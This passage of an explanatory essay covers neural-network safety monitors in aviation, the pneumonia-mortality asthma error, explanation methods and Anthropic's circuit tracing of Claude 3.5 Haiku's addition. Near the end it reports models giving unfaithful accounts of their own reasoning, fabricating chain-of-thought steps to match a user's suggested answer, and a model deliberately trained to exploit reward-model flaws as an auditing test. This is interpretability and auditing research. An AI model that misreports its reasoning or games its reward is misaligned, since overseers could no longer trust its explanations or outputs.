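where m is a safety margin. With v = 50 m/s, t = 1 second, a = 20 m/s² and m = 50 metres, H is 50 + 62.5 + 50 = 162.5 metres. At 100 m/s it is 400 metres.

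The monitor has to act slightly earlier, because the network can speed up the descent before the next check. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the network can add at most 2 m/s to the descent in that time, the aircraft loses up to about 5 metres and then needs another 170 to recover. The monitor should therefore take over at about 175 metres.

In general, let S be the set of states from which the backup can recover. The monitor lets the network stay in control only if

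F(s, u) is in S for every command u that the network could give,

where F is the aircraft's motion until the next check. The network itself does not appear in this condition. A proof that the monitor and backup work therefore holds for any network, and developers can retrain the network without repeating it. This is a great advantage over the proofs about ACAS Xu, which apply to one set of weights.

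A similar system already protects human pilots. The US Air Force's F-16s have had automatic ground collision avoidance since 2014. It continually compares a predicted recovery manoeuvre with a digital map of the terrain and takes over at the last moment, for example when the pilot has lost consciousness. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

The method works well here because the danger is easy to measure and pulling up nearly always helps. It can fail if the map lacks a new tower or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong. A larger safety margin prevents some of these failures but causes more unnecessary takeovers. A similar problem led Uber to delay its car's braking. With another aircraft nearby, no single manoeuvre is always safe, and the monitor has to make assumptions about what the other pilot will do.

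Runtime assurance is least useful for perception. If PilotEye misses a glider, its output is the same as for an empty sky, and a simple monitor has nothing to compare it with. A second sensor would help, but if a conventional system could reliably detect the glider, there would be little need for the network. In a joint report on visual traffic detection, EASA and Daedalean discuss monitors that look for pictures unlike the training data. These can detect a dirty lens or thick fog, but are less likely to catch an ordinary-looking picture that the network gets wrong. The network's own confidence is also a poor guide. KataGo, for example, estimated a 99% chance of winning in games it lost.

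### The EU AI Act

Aviation's demands are more detailed than those of the EU AI Act, which covers many industries. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside assessment, or if it serves one of several listed purposes in areas such as education and critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system must explain its capabilities and limits well enough for users to interpret its outputs. People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system. It must also be appropriately accurate and robust, including against deliberate attacks. The Act sets no failure rate and does not require the model itself to be interpretable.

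These duties apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the EU to take them into account in its aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. For other industries, the duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

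### Whether the rules keep out safer systems

Delaying certification can allow accidents that a network would have prevented. The joint committee began work in 2019, and seven years later pilots still have no certified system that can spot a silent glider. If a pilot missed half of such gliders and a network independently missed 10%, together they would miss 5%. Even if the pilot grew careless and missed 80%, together they would miss 8%, far less than the 50% that the more careful pilot would miss alone. EASA accepts that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't.

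Some engineers want regulators to judge a system by what it does rather than how it works. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes one who argues that pilots don't care whether a function uses a network, only that it works and alerts them if it fails. Authorities already license pilots after examinations and supervised flights, even though they can't inspect how a pilot's brain reaches decisions.

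The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the opposite view. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association considers black-box systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, and says that calling a system "AI" doesn't justify accepting less control.

The case for faster approval is strong for a warning system like PilotEye. If it misses a glider, the pilot is usually no worse off than without it, as long as they keep looking out of the window. The example above is somewhat too favourable, because haze hides gliders from both cameras and eyes, so the system's misses and the pilot's are not independent. But level C is open to such systems, and slow rule-making holds them back more than any requirement that a network can't meet.

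The argument is much weaker for a network that controls the aircraft, because its mistakes can cause accidents that otherwise wouldn't happen. It is also hard to show that a network is safer than pilots. If airline crews caused one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours, it would take 30 million hours without one to show that a network did at least as well. Manufacturers could collect some of that evidence by running the network alongside the crew without giving it control, but those flights would not show how an aircraft responds to the network's mistakes.

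## Predicting death from pneumonia with a model nobody can read

In the 1990s, medical researchers had to decide whether to let neural networks influence how doctors treated people with pneumonia. The networks were among their most accurate models for predicting which patients were in danger, but the researchers decided against using them after a readable model, trained on the same kind of data, predicted that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

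### The rule about asthma

Doctors must decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model that might help. Their data covered 14,199 hospital patients, about 11% of whom died, with 46 facts about each, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One of the models was a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights, which is tiny by today's standards.

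All eight models did well. Of the 30% or so of test patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other across the range tested. The network was among the best three, but so was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

The network's advantage looks larger in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data on 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. The study predicted severe complications and emergency admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without one. Guessing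 scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives scores of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, apparently from this test. The gap probably exaggerates the network's advantage, because logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on half as many patients. The researchers suspected that the regression's procedure for choosing variables had gone wrong on the full set. A program that learns if-then rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network.

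Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe this rule learner. One of its rules classed patients as low risk if they were under 23 and had more than a certain level of oxygen in their blood. According to Caruana and colleagues, it also produced the rule

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x).

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but pneumonia patients with a history of asthma really did die less often than other patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was effective enough to lower their death rate below that of the others. Caruana (2017), who had worked on the networks, later added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

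The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have retrained the networks without the asthma patients, or removed asthma from the inputs. But they had found this error only because another model was readable, and they worried that the networks might have learned others that the rule learner had missed. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma error too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

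Doctors still use a scoring system built from data on the same 14,199 patients. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) sorts patients into five risk classes. In the usual version, a man gets one point for each year of his age, 30 for cancer and 20 for very fast breathing. A 60-year-old man with both scores 110, which puts him in the second-highest class. Asthma adds no points. Studies in several countries have since found that the system improves care.

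### Why testing could not reveal the error

The models learned to estimate

P(death | patient's condition, usual care),

but to decide whom to send home, a doctor needs to know

P(death | patient's condition, treatment at home).

Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under usual care, compared with 11% of the others, and that 25% of those with asthma would die if sent home. A model that rates asthma patients as low risk will score well on the test data, because the asthma patients in that data also received intensive care. Changing its prediction for them to 25% would lower its score. More records from the same hospitals would not fix this, and neither would records from other hospitals if doctors there also treat asthma patients intensively.

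The researchers knew of this weakness in their data. Ambrosino and colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues in their 1997 study, stated their assumption that patients at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. Sending randomly chosen patients home would be the best test of this assumption, but it would be unethical. Cooper and colleagues instead suggested a trial in which randomly chosen doctors would receive the model's advice and could still overrule it.

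Including patients treated at home, as the 2005 study did, solves only part of the problem. At one setting, the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and 5 of them (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, also with 5 bad outcomes (1.8%). By the study's cost estimates, following the network would have saved roughly $1.5 billion a year among patients who came to US emergency departments. But at least 114 of the 394 patients had been treated in hospital, so the 1.3% doesn't measure how they would have fared at home.

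In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that a model with the asthma pattern left in suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. The model becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide on that care.

### Graphs that a doctor can edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with an additive model, in which each variable makes a separate contribution:

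ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Here p is the probability of death, β sets the average risk, and each f is a curve learned in training. In ordinary logistic regression every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues built the curves from many small decision trees, so a curve can be flat up to age 50 and then rise steeply. They also added ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, and a doctor can view each of these terms as a coloured map.

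A doctor can do the calculation by hand. With an average risk of 10%, β is about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of 30%. If the patient also has asthma and the model's asthma term is −0.3, the total falls to −1.15 and the risk to 24%. A doctor who looks at the asthma graph can see that the term wrongly lowers the risk and set it to zero, which restores the 30%.

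Setting the term to zero makes the model treat asthma as harmless, although people with asthma are at much higher risk without hospital care. The doctor can raise the term above zero, but the data don't show by how much. Retraining the model without asthma could also bring the error back, because the model might attribute some of asthma's effect to other features, such as wheezing.

The graphs showed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The researchers in the 1990s had noticed neither pattern. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the database recorded normal values as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the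 first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an accident of the training data.

Someone can look through 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the model for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. So Caruana and colleagues showed the largest terms for individual patients. This explains single predictions well, but an error in one of the thousands of other terms could go unnoticed for a long time.

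### X-rays and the hospitals they came from

A network that reads images can pick up misleading patterns that nobody has listed as a variable. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three US hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on.

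One reason was that the networks could detect where an X-ray came from. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital system was right more than 99.9% of the time. The source helped predict pneumonia because about 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed it, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai X-ray as riskier than those from elsewhere would have had an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images.

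The problem returned during the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), found that their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The loss was about the same whichever of two datasets they trained on, even though one came from a single region. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) removed several known differences between sources, including patients' ages and the position of the lungs in the picture, but its networks could still tell the sources apart. One possible clue was an X-ray machine that a hospital used only on its COVID ward. A review described in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (2023) concluded that none of the COVID imaging models it examined was fit for clinical use.

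Testing a model at another hospital can expose a shortcut like this, because the clue is missing or means something different there. Such a test would probably not reveal the asthma error, so that error is the stronger argument for being able to read a model.

A much older story illustrates the same problem as the X-rays but is probably untrue. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find tanks in photographs. It seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that all the photographs with tanks were taken in cloudy weather and all the others in sunny weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation by the writer Gwern Branwen, found no original source. In other versions the network relied on the time of day or, as Marvin Minsky told it, on how the film was developed. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version printed in 1992 that already calls the story a legend. Branwen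 suggests that the story grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about a real project at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers on that project had prepared their photographs to avoid the problem.

### Is an unreadable model worth having?

The mathematician A. K. Dewdney complained in his 1997 book *Yes, We Have No Neutrons* that people could build a successful network without understanding how it worked. He called the result an unreadable table of numbers with no value for science. The writer Roger Bridgman replied that most people who build networks are engineers, and that an unreadable table is well worth having if a useful machine can read it.

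Bridgman's reply is partly fair, since a hospital doesn't need a theory of pneumonia to decide whom to admit. But Bridgman assumes that people can tell whether the machine is useful, and here they could not tell from its test results.

In a 2019 article, the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems by comparing them to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medical theories that seemed to explain why a treatment should help have often turned out to be wrong. London concluded that doctors should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable, and that patients could die if insisting on explanations rules out the better system.

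Unlike aspirin, the pneumonia network had not been tested in a trial. A drug trial shows what a drug does by comparing patients who take it with patients who don't. The test of the network only compared its predictions with records of patients whom doctors had already treated in their usual way. A trial of the kind Cooper and colleagues proposed would have provided better evidence, and there would have been a strong case for using a network that passed it. Even then, the average result could have hidden the network's error about asthma. If the network's advice prevented 40 deaths among other patients but caused 20 among those with asthma, the trial would favour the network, even though correcting the error could have prevented those 20 deaths.

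Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's designers, made a similar case in 2020. He asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works, and then asked whether the AI should be illegal. If both rates come from a fair trial with comparable patients, most people would reasonably choose the AI. But Hinton's example assumes a known cure rate, which the researchers didn't have. An AUC of 0.86 measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, not how many survive if doctors follow its advice.

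The asthma case fits best with Cynthia Rudin's position that designers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. A person could find the error in the rule learner before it harmed anyone, and correct it in logistic regression without retraining. But a readable model only gives people the chance to notice an error. Both readable models contained the asthma error, and it took someone who knew about the disease to recognize it. People could have mistaken a less familiar error for a medical discovery.

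The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people mean several things by "interpretable". They may want to trust a model, to learn about causes, to know whether it will work elsewhere or to check that it is fair. They may also mean that a person can work through the whole model, or only that each part has a clear meaning. The rule learner in the 1997 study was interpretable mainly in the last sense. Its models contained 204 rules on average, too many to apply by hand in an emergency department, but anyone could read the one about asthma. That rule didn't show why asthma patients survived more often, so people had to find the cause themselves. If they hadn't, they might have believed the rule.

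### Explaining a network after training

If a hospital does use a network, a second program can try to explain its predictions. Three kinds of method are common.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, for example by hiding parts of a picture, and records how the network's output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the largest weights as the explanation.

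SHAP, a method introduced by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a network predicts a 10% risk of death with no information about a patient, 20% given only the patient's age, 8% given only their asthma and 12% given both. Adding age raises the risk by 10 points if it comes first and by 4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 7. Adding asthma lowers the risk by 2 points if it comes first and by 8 if it comes second, so its share is −5. The two shares add up to the 2-point rise from 10% to 12%.

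A saliency map shows which pixels of an image most affect the output. The simplest kind calculates |∂f/∂xᵢ|, how strongly the output f responds to a small change in pixel i, and displays large values as bright spots.

SHAP might well have shown a negative share for asthma in the pneumonia network. The researchers could even have found this without SHAP, by switching the asthma input on and off. But post-hoc methods are less useful when people don't know what to look for. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several on networks they had trained to rely on misleading clues. The methods were ineffective when users didn't know the clue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some methods also wrongly indicated that a network relied on clues it did not use.

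Adebayo and colleagues had already reported a more basic problem in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network that classified photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change completely during this process. Simple gradient maps did change, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even after the predictions had become meaningless. These maps mostly traced the edges in the photograph. A doctor could therefore see the outline of a lung highlighted and conclude that the network had used it, even though a network that had learned nothing would have produced nearly the same map.

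A method that passes this check may still explain the network wrongly, and people can deliberately design a model to cause such errors. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable* (2026), turns Rudin's criticism into a dilemma. He argues that a black box is no longer a black box if its explanations are always right, and that nobody can trust them if they are sometimes wrong. The second claim goes too far, because an explanation that is usually right can still give an investigator something to check. It is still a good objection to relying on such an explanation for a single patient, because nobody knows whether it is wrong in that case. Researchers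 who try to recover a network's own computation hope to avoid this problem.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

If readable models were much less accurate, the choice would be harder. On both of their hospital tasks, Caruana and colleagues found almost no loss:

| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
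| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees, too many for a person to follow. Caruana and colleagues included no new network in the comparison, but they write that the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data. That would put them at about 0.86, level with the best additive model. The additive model's extra accuracy over logistic regression came partly from the shape of its curves. When Caruana and colleagues replaced exact values with ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54, the additive model lost about 0.01.

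Rudin gives an even simpler example from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial program, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again and can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin and colleagues found a rule that is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. She argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

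All these examples use tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of offences. Photographs and X-rays are different, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In 2019, Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, and it was about as accurate as similar opaque networks. A person can see which parts it matched, but the network still computes their similarity using many unreadable weights.

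Kayser-Bril believes lawmakers could require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. Such a list has been available for pneumonia since 1997.

### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Some experiments suggest that explanations help people notice when a model relies on the wrong clues. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten of them trusted it at first. After the explanation method LIME highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who named snow as a likely clue rose from 12 to 25. However, snow is much easier to recognise as irrelevant than most clues in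 an X-ray.

Readable models don't always help people spot mistakes either. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them. A busy doctor might therefore miss the next asthma error even with a readable model, since the people who caught the first one were studying the model and not using it to make quick decisions.

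In a study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own.

| Help from a model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
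| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations were pictures that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. They recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In another experiment with chest X-rays, Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave physicians advice that supposedly came from an AI, along with one of two types of explanation. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the relevant area marked on the X-ray were right about 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw similar X-rays from earlier patients. When the advice was wrong, physicians were right only about a quarter of the time with either type of explanation.

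Later studies don't show a clear benefit from explanations either. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that explanations had no significant effect on how well the people and the AI performed together. In a 2025 study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, Olya Rezaeian and colleagues found that more detailed explanations did not always improve trust or accuracy, though the study is too small to be strong evidence by itself.

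Kayser-Bril complains that some specialists have responded by studying users' psychology to design black boxes that inspire trust. In the X-ray experiments, more trust would have helped only when the advice was right. If doctors had put more trust in a model that had learned the asthma rule, they would have sent more people with asthma home.

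## How a language model adds 36 and 59

Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP compare a network's inputs with its outputs, and they can be wrong about the steps in between. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those steps. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an account of how one of the company's language models adds 36 and 59. The sum is easy and its answer is undisputed, so it is a good example of how much such an account can explain and how researchers can check it.

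*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. It found that the model uses two paths, neither of which has to carry, instead of adding column by column. One path estimates that the total is near 92, and the other computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate has to be accurate to within about five; an estimate of 89 would have given 85.

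### Why the model's own account is not evidence

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This would be evidence of carrying only if

P(account | the model carried) > P(account | the model did not carry),

and there is little reason to think so. The model learned to add by predicting the results of sums, and it learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, which usually mention carrying. Ordinary training does not check whether the explanation matches the activations that produced the answer. The model would probably have written the same thing whatever method it had used.

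A chain of thought is different because it can affect the answer that follows, but a model can make up its steps too. In another experiment, Claude had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model apparently worked backwards from the 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps led to those instead. When the problem was a square root that the model could calculate, the suggested answer did not change the result.

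### Activations as sums of features

It is hard to understand a network by looking at one neuron (a single unit) at a time, because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and therefore spread each concept over many neurons.

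If so, the activations x at some point in the network are approximately a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction that stands for one concept, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the current text. Only a few of the f values should differ from zero at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions. It turns x into a long list of f values, rebuilds x from them and trains on the loss

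L = ‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose x is (1, 1) and the autoencoder has feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild x almost perfectly by using the first two with strength 1 each, or the third alone with strength 1.41. The total strength is 2 with the two features and 1.41 with the one, so the second term is smaller for the single feature.

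This preference makes the result easier to read, but it can mislead. If the network represents "red" and "square" separately and the two often occur together, the autoencoder may learn a single feature for red squares. People then name the features by looking at the texts or pictures that activate them most.

A convincing name is weak evidence by itself that a feature matters. Sparse autoencoders can find features that score well on common measures even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some saliency maps have the same problem. To show that a feature matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

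### The substitute model

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations at one point but not how the network gets from one point to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic used to trace those steps. A transformer alternates attention with ordinary layers of weighted sums. The researchers trained a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, for the ordinary layers and left attention as it was.

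Each feature in the substitute reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If aₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, the substitute's output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + … + D_ℓa_ℓ,

where the D tables hold the features' contributions to that layer. Training reduces the difference between ŷ_ℓ and the original layer's output, and again penalises active features. This penalty levels off for strong features, so it comes closer to counting how many are active than to adding up their strengths. For Haiku, the largest substitute had 30 million features.

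The substitute only approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the best substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. They left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

For any single prompt, researchers can make the substitute's output exactly match the original model's by fixing the attention at its original values and adding back whatever the substitute missed. These additions are called error nodes, and nobody can interpret them. Because the corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

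### The graph for 36 + 59

Once attention is fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t).

Suppose the features "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" contribute 0.8 and 0.9 to a third feature that switches on above 1.2. Neither is enough alone, but together they contribute 1.7, so the third feature is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. An attribution graph maps all such contributions for one prompt.

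Such a graph can have millions of connections. A program removes the least important ones, and the smaller graph typically has a tenth as many features and other nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

To find out what the features in the addition graph do, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. Some features responded to a range of totals and others to particular last digits. In simplified form, the two main paths are:

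| Path | Information about 59 | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Near 57 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |

The graph also contains a path of medium precision. The features in the third column work like entries in an addition table that the model has memorised, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why it needs them. A feature's input has the form u(a) + v(b) + c, where a and b are the two numbers. For any choice of u and v,

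input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input would then also be positive for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would respond to a wrong sum. For the same reason, a single unit cannot compute XOR. The table entries provide the extra step needed to recognise a total.

### Testing the graph on the real model

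The graph describes the substitute, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9. This result alone does not rule out carrying, since the school method would also carry a 1 from 9 + 9. The "near 92" features stayed mostly intact, which is more informative. In the school method, the tens digit depends on a carry from the units, but the model's rough estimate did not seem to depend on the units path.

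Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiments also guarantee some of the agreement with the graphs, because the researchers hold certain activations at the changed values. They regard changes in the model's final output as the best evidence.

A test outside arithmetic is more convincing, because Lindsey and colleagues had identified the "6 plus 9" feature on simple sums. The feature also became active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

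### How much the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement about prompts they chose themselves, so it does not mean they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. They call their published examples a biased sample of successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

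One large gap is that the graphs don't explain why attention moves particular information from one token to another; they only trace what it moves. In the cosine example, they show that the model used the suggested answer, but not why it attended to the suggestion.

Results on medical questions were mixed. Given a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, the model suggested asking about her vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the text never named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but it was unclear from the graph whether it had compared different heart conditions.

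The substitute can also reach the same output as the original through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small logical network whose steps were known. The substitute could replace a chain of steps with a sum of direct connections, which gave the right output but hid how the network had reached it. The penalty on active features encouraged this, because leaving out intermediate steps requires fewer features. The study also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models.

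Interventions can sometimes settle whether a model uses an intermediate step. Haiku's graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas shows both a path through Texas and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the intermediate step exists in the real model, but researchers can only test for a hidden step if they already suspect it.

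### Other accounts of addition

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by studying neurons directly. They found that several open language models do arithmetic with what they call a bag of heuristics. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern and makes some answers more likely. One neuron, for example, raised the probability of tokens such as "5" and "005", and the researchers classified it as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to results that match the pattern 005. No such neuron solves a sum alone, but if one favours answers in the nineties and another favours answers ending in 5, together they favour 95.

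Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with this. The agreement is reassuring because the two groups studied different models, and one group did so without using a substitute model.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the process differently. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward. The models seem to add by combining positions on it, much as one adds times on a clock. On a circle with ten digits, each digit is 36 degrees from the next, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180. The digit at 180 degrees is 5, so this method gives the last digit of the sum without a separate carry.

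These accounts do not necessarily conflict. The helix mainly describes how a model represents numbers, while the heuristics and table entries describe how it uses them. The pentagons in Bai and colleagues' multiplication network are a similar pattern. The accounts plausibly describe the same behaviour at different levels, but nobody has shown that any of them covers everything a large model does when it adds.

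### Is the programme worth pursuing?

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argued that people should not deploy extremely capable AI without understanding how it works, and that interpretability research was in a race with the growing abilities of models. Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

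The best evidence for this hope comes from models with planted faults. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score its answers during training. For example, the programs supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems followed by a verse about the poem. Four teams investigated the model without being told about this goal. Three discovered it, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data.

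Lindsey and colleagues then found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 cases when they presented the same text without the conversation format. In one example, suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, they already knew what the model had been trained to do, and finding an unknown fault would be harder.

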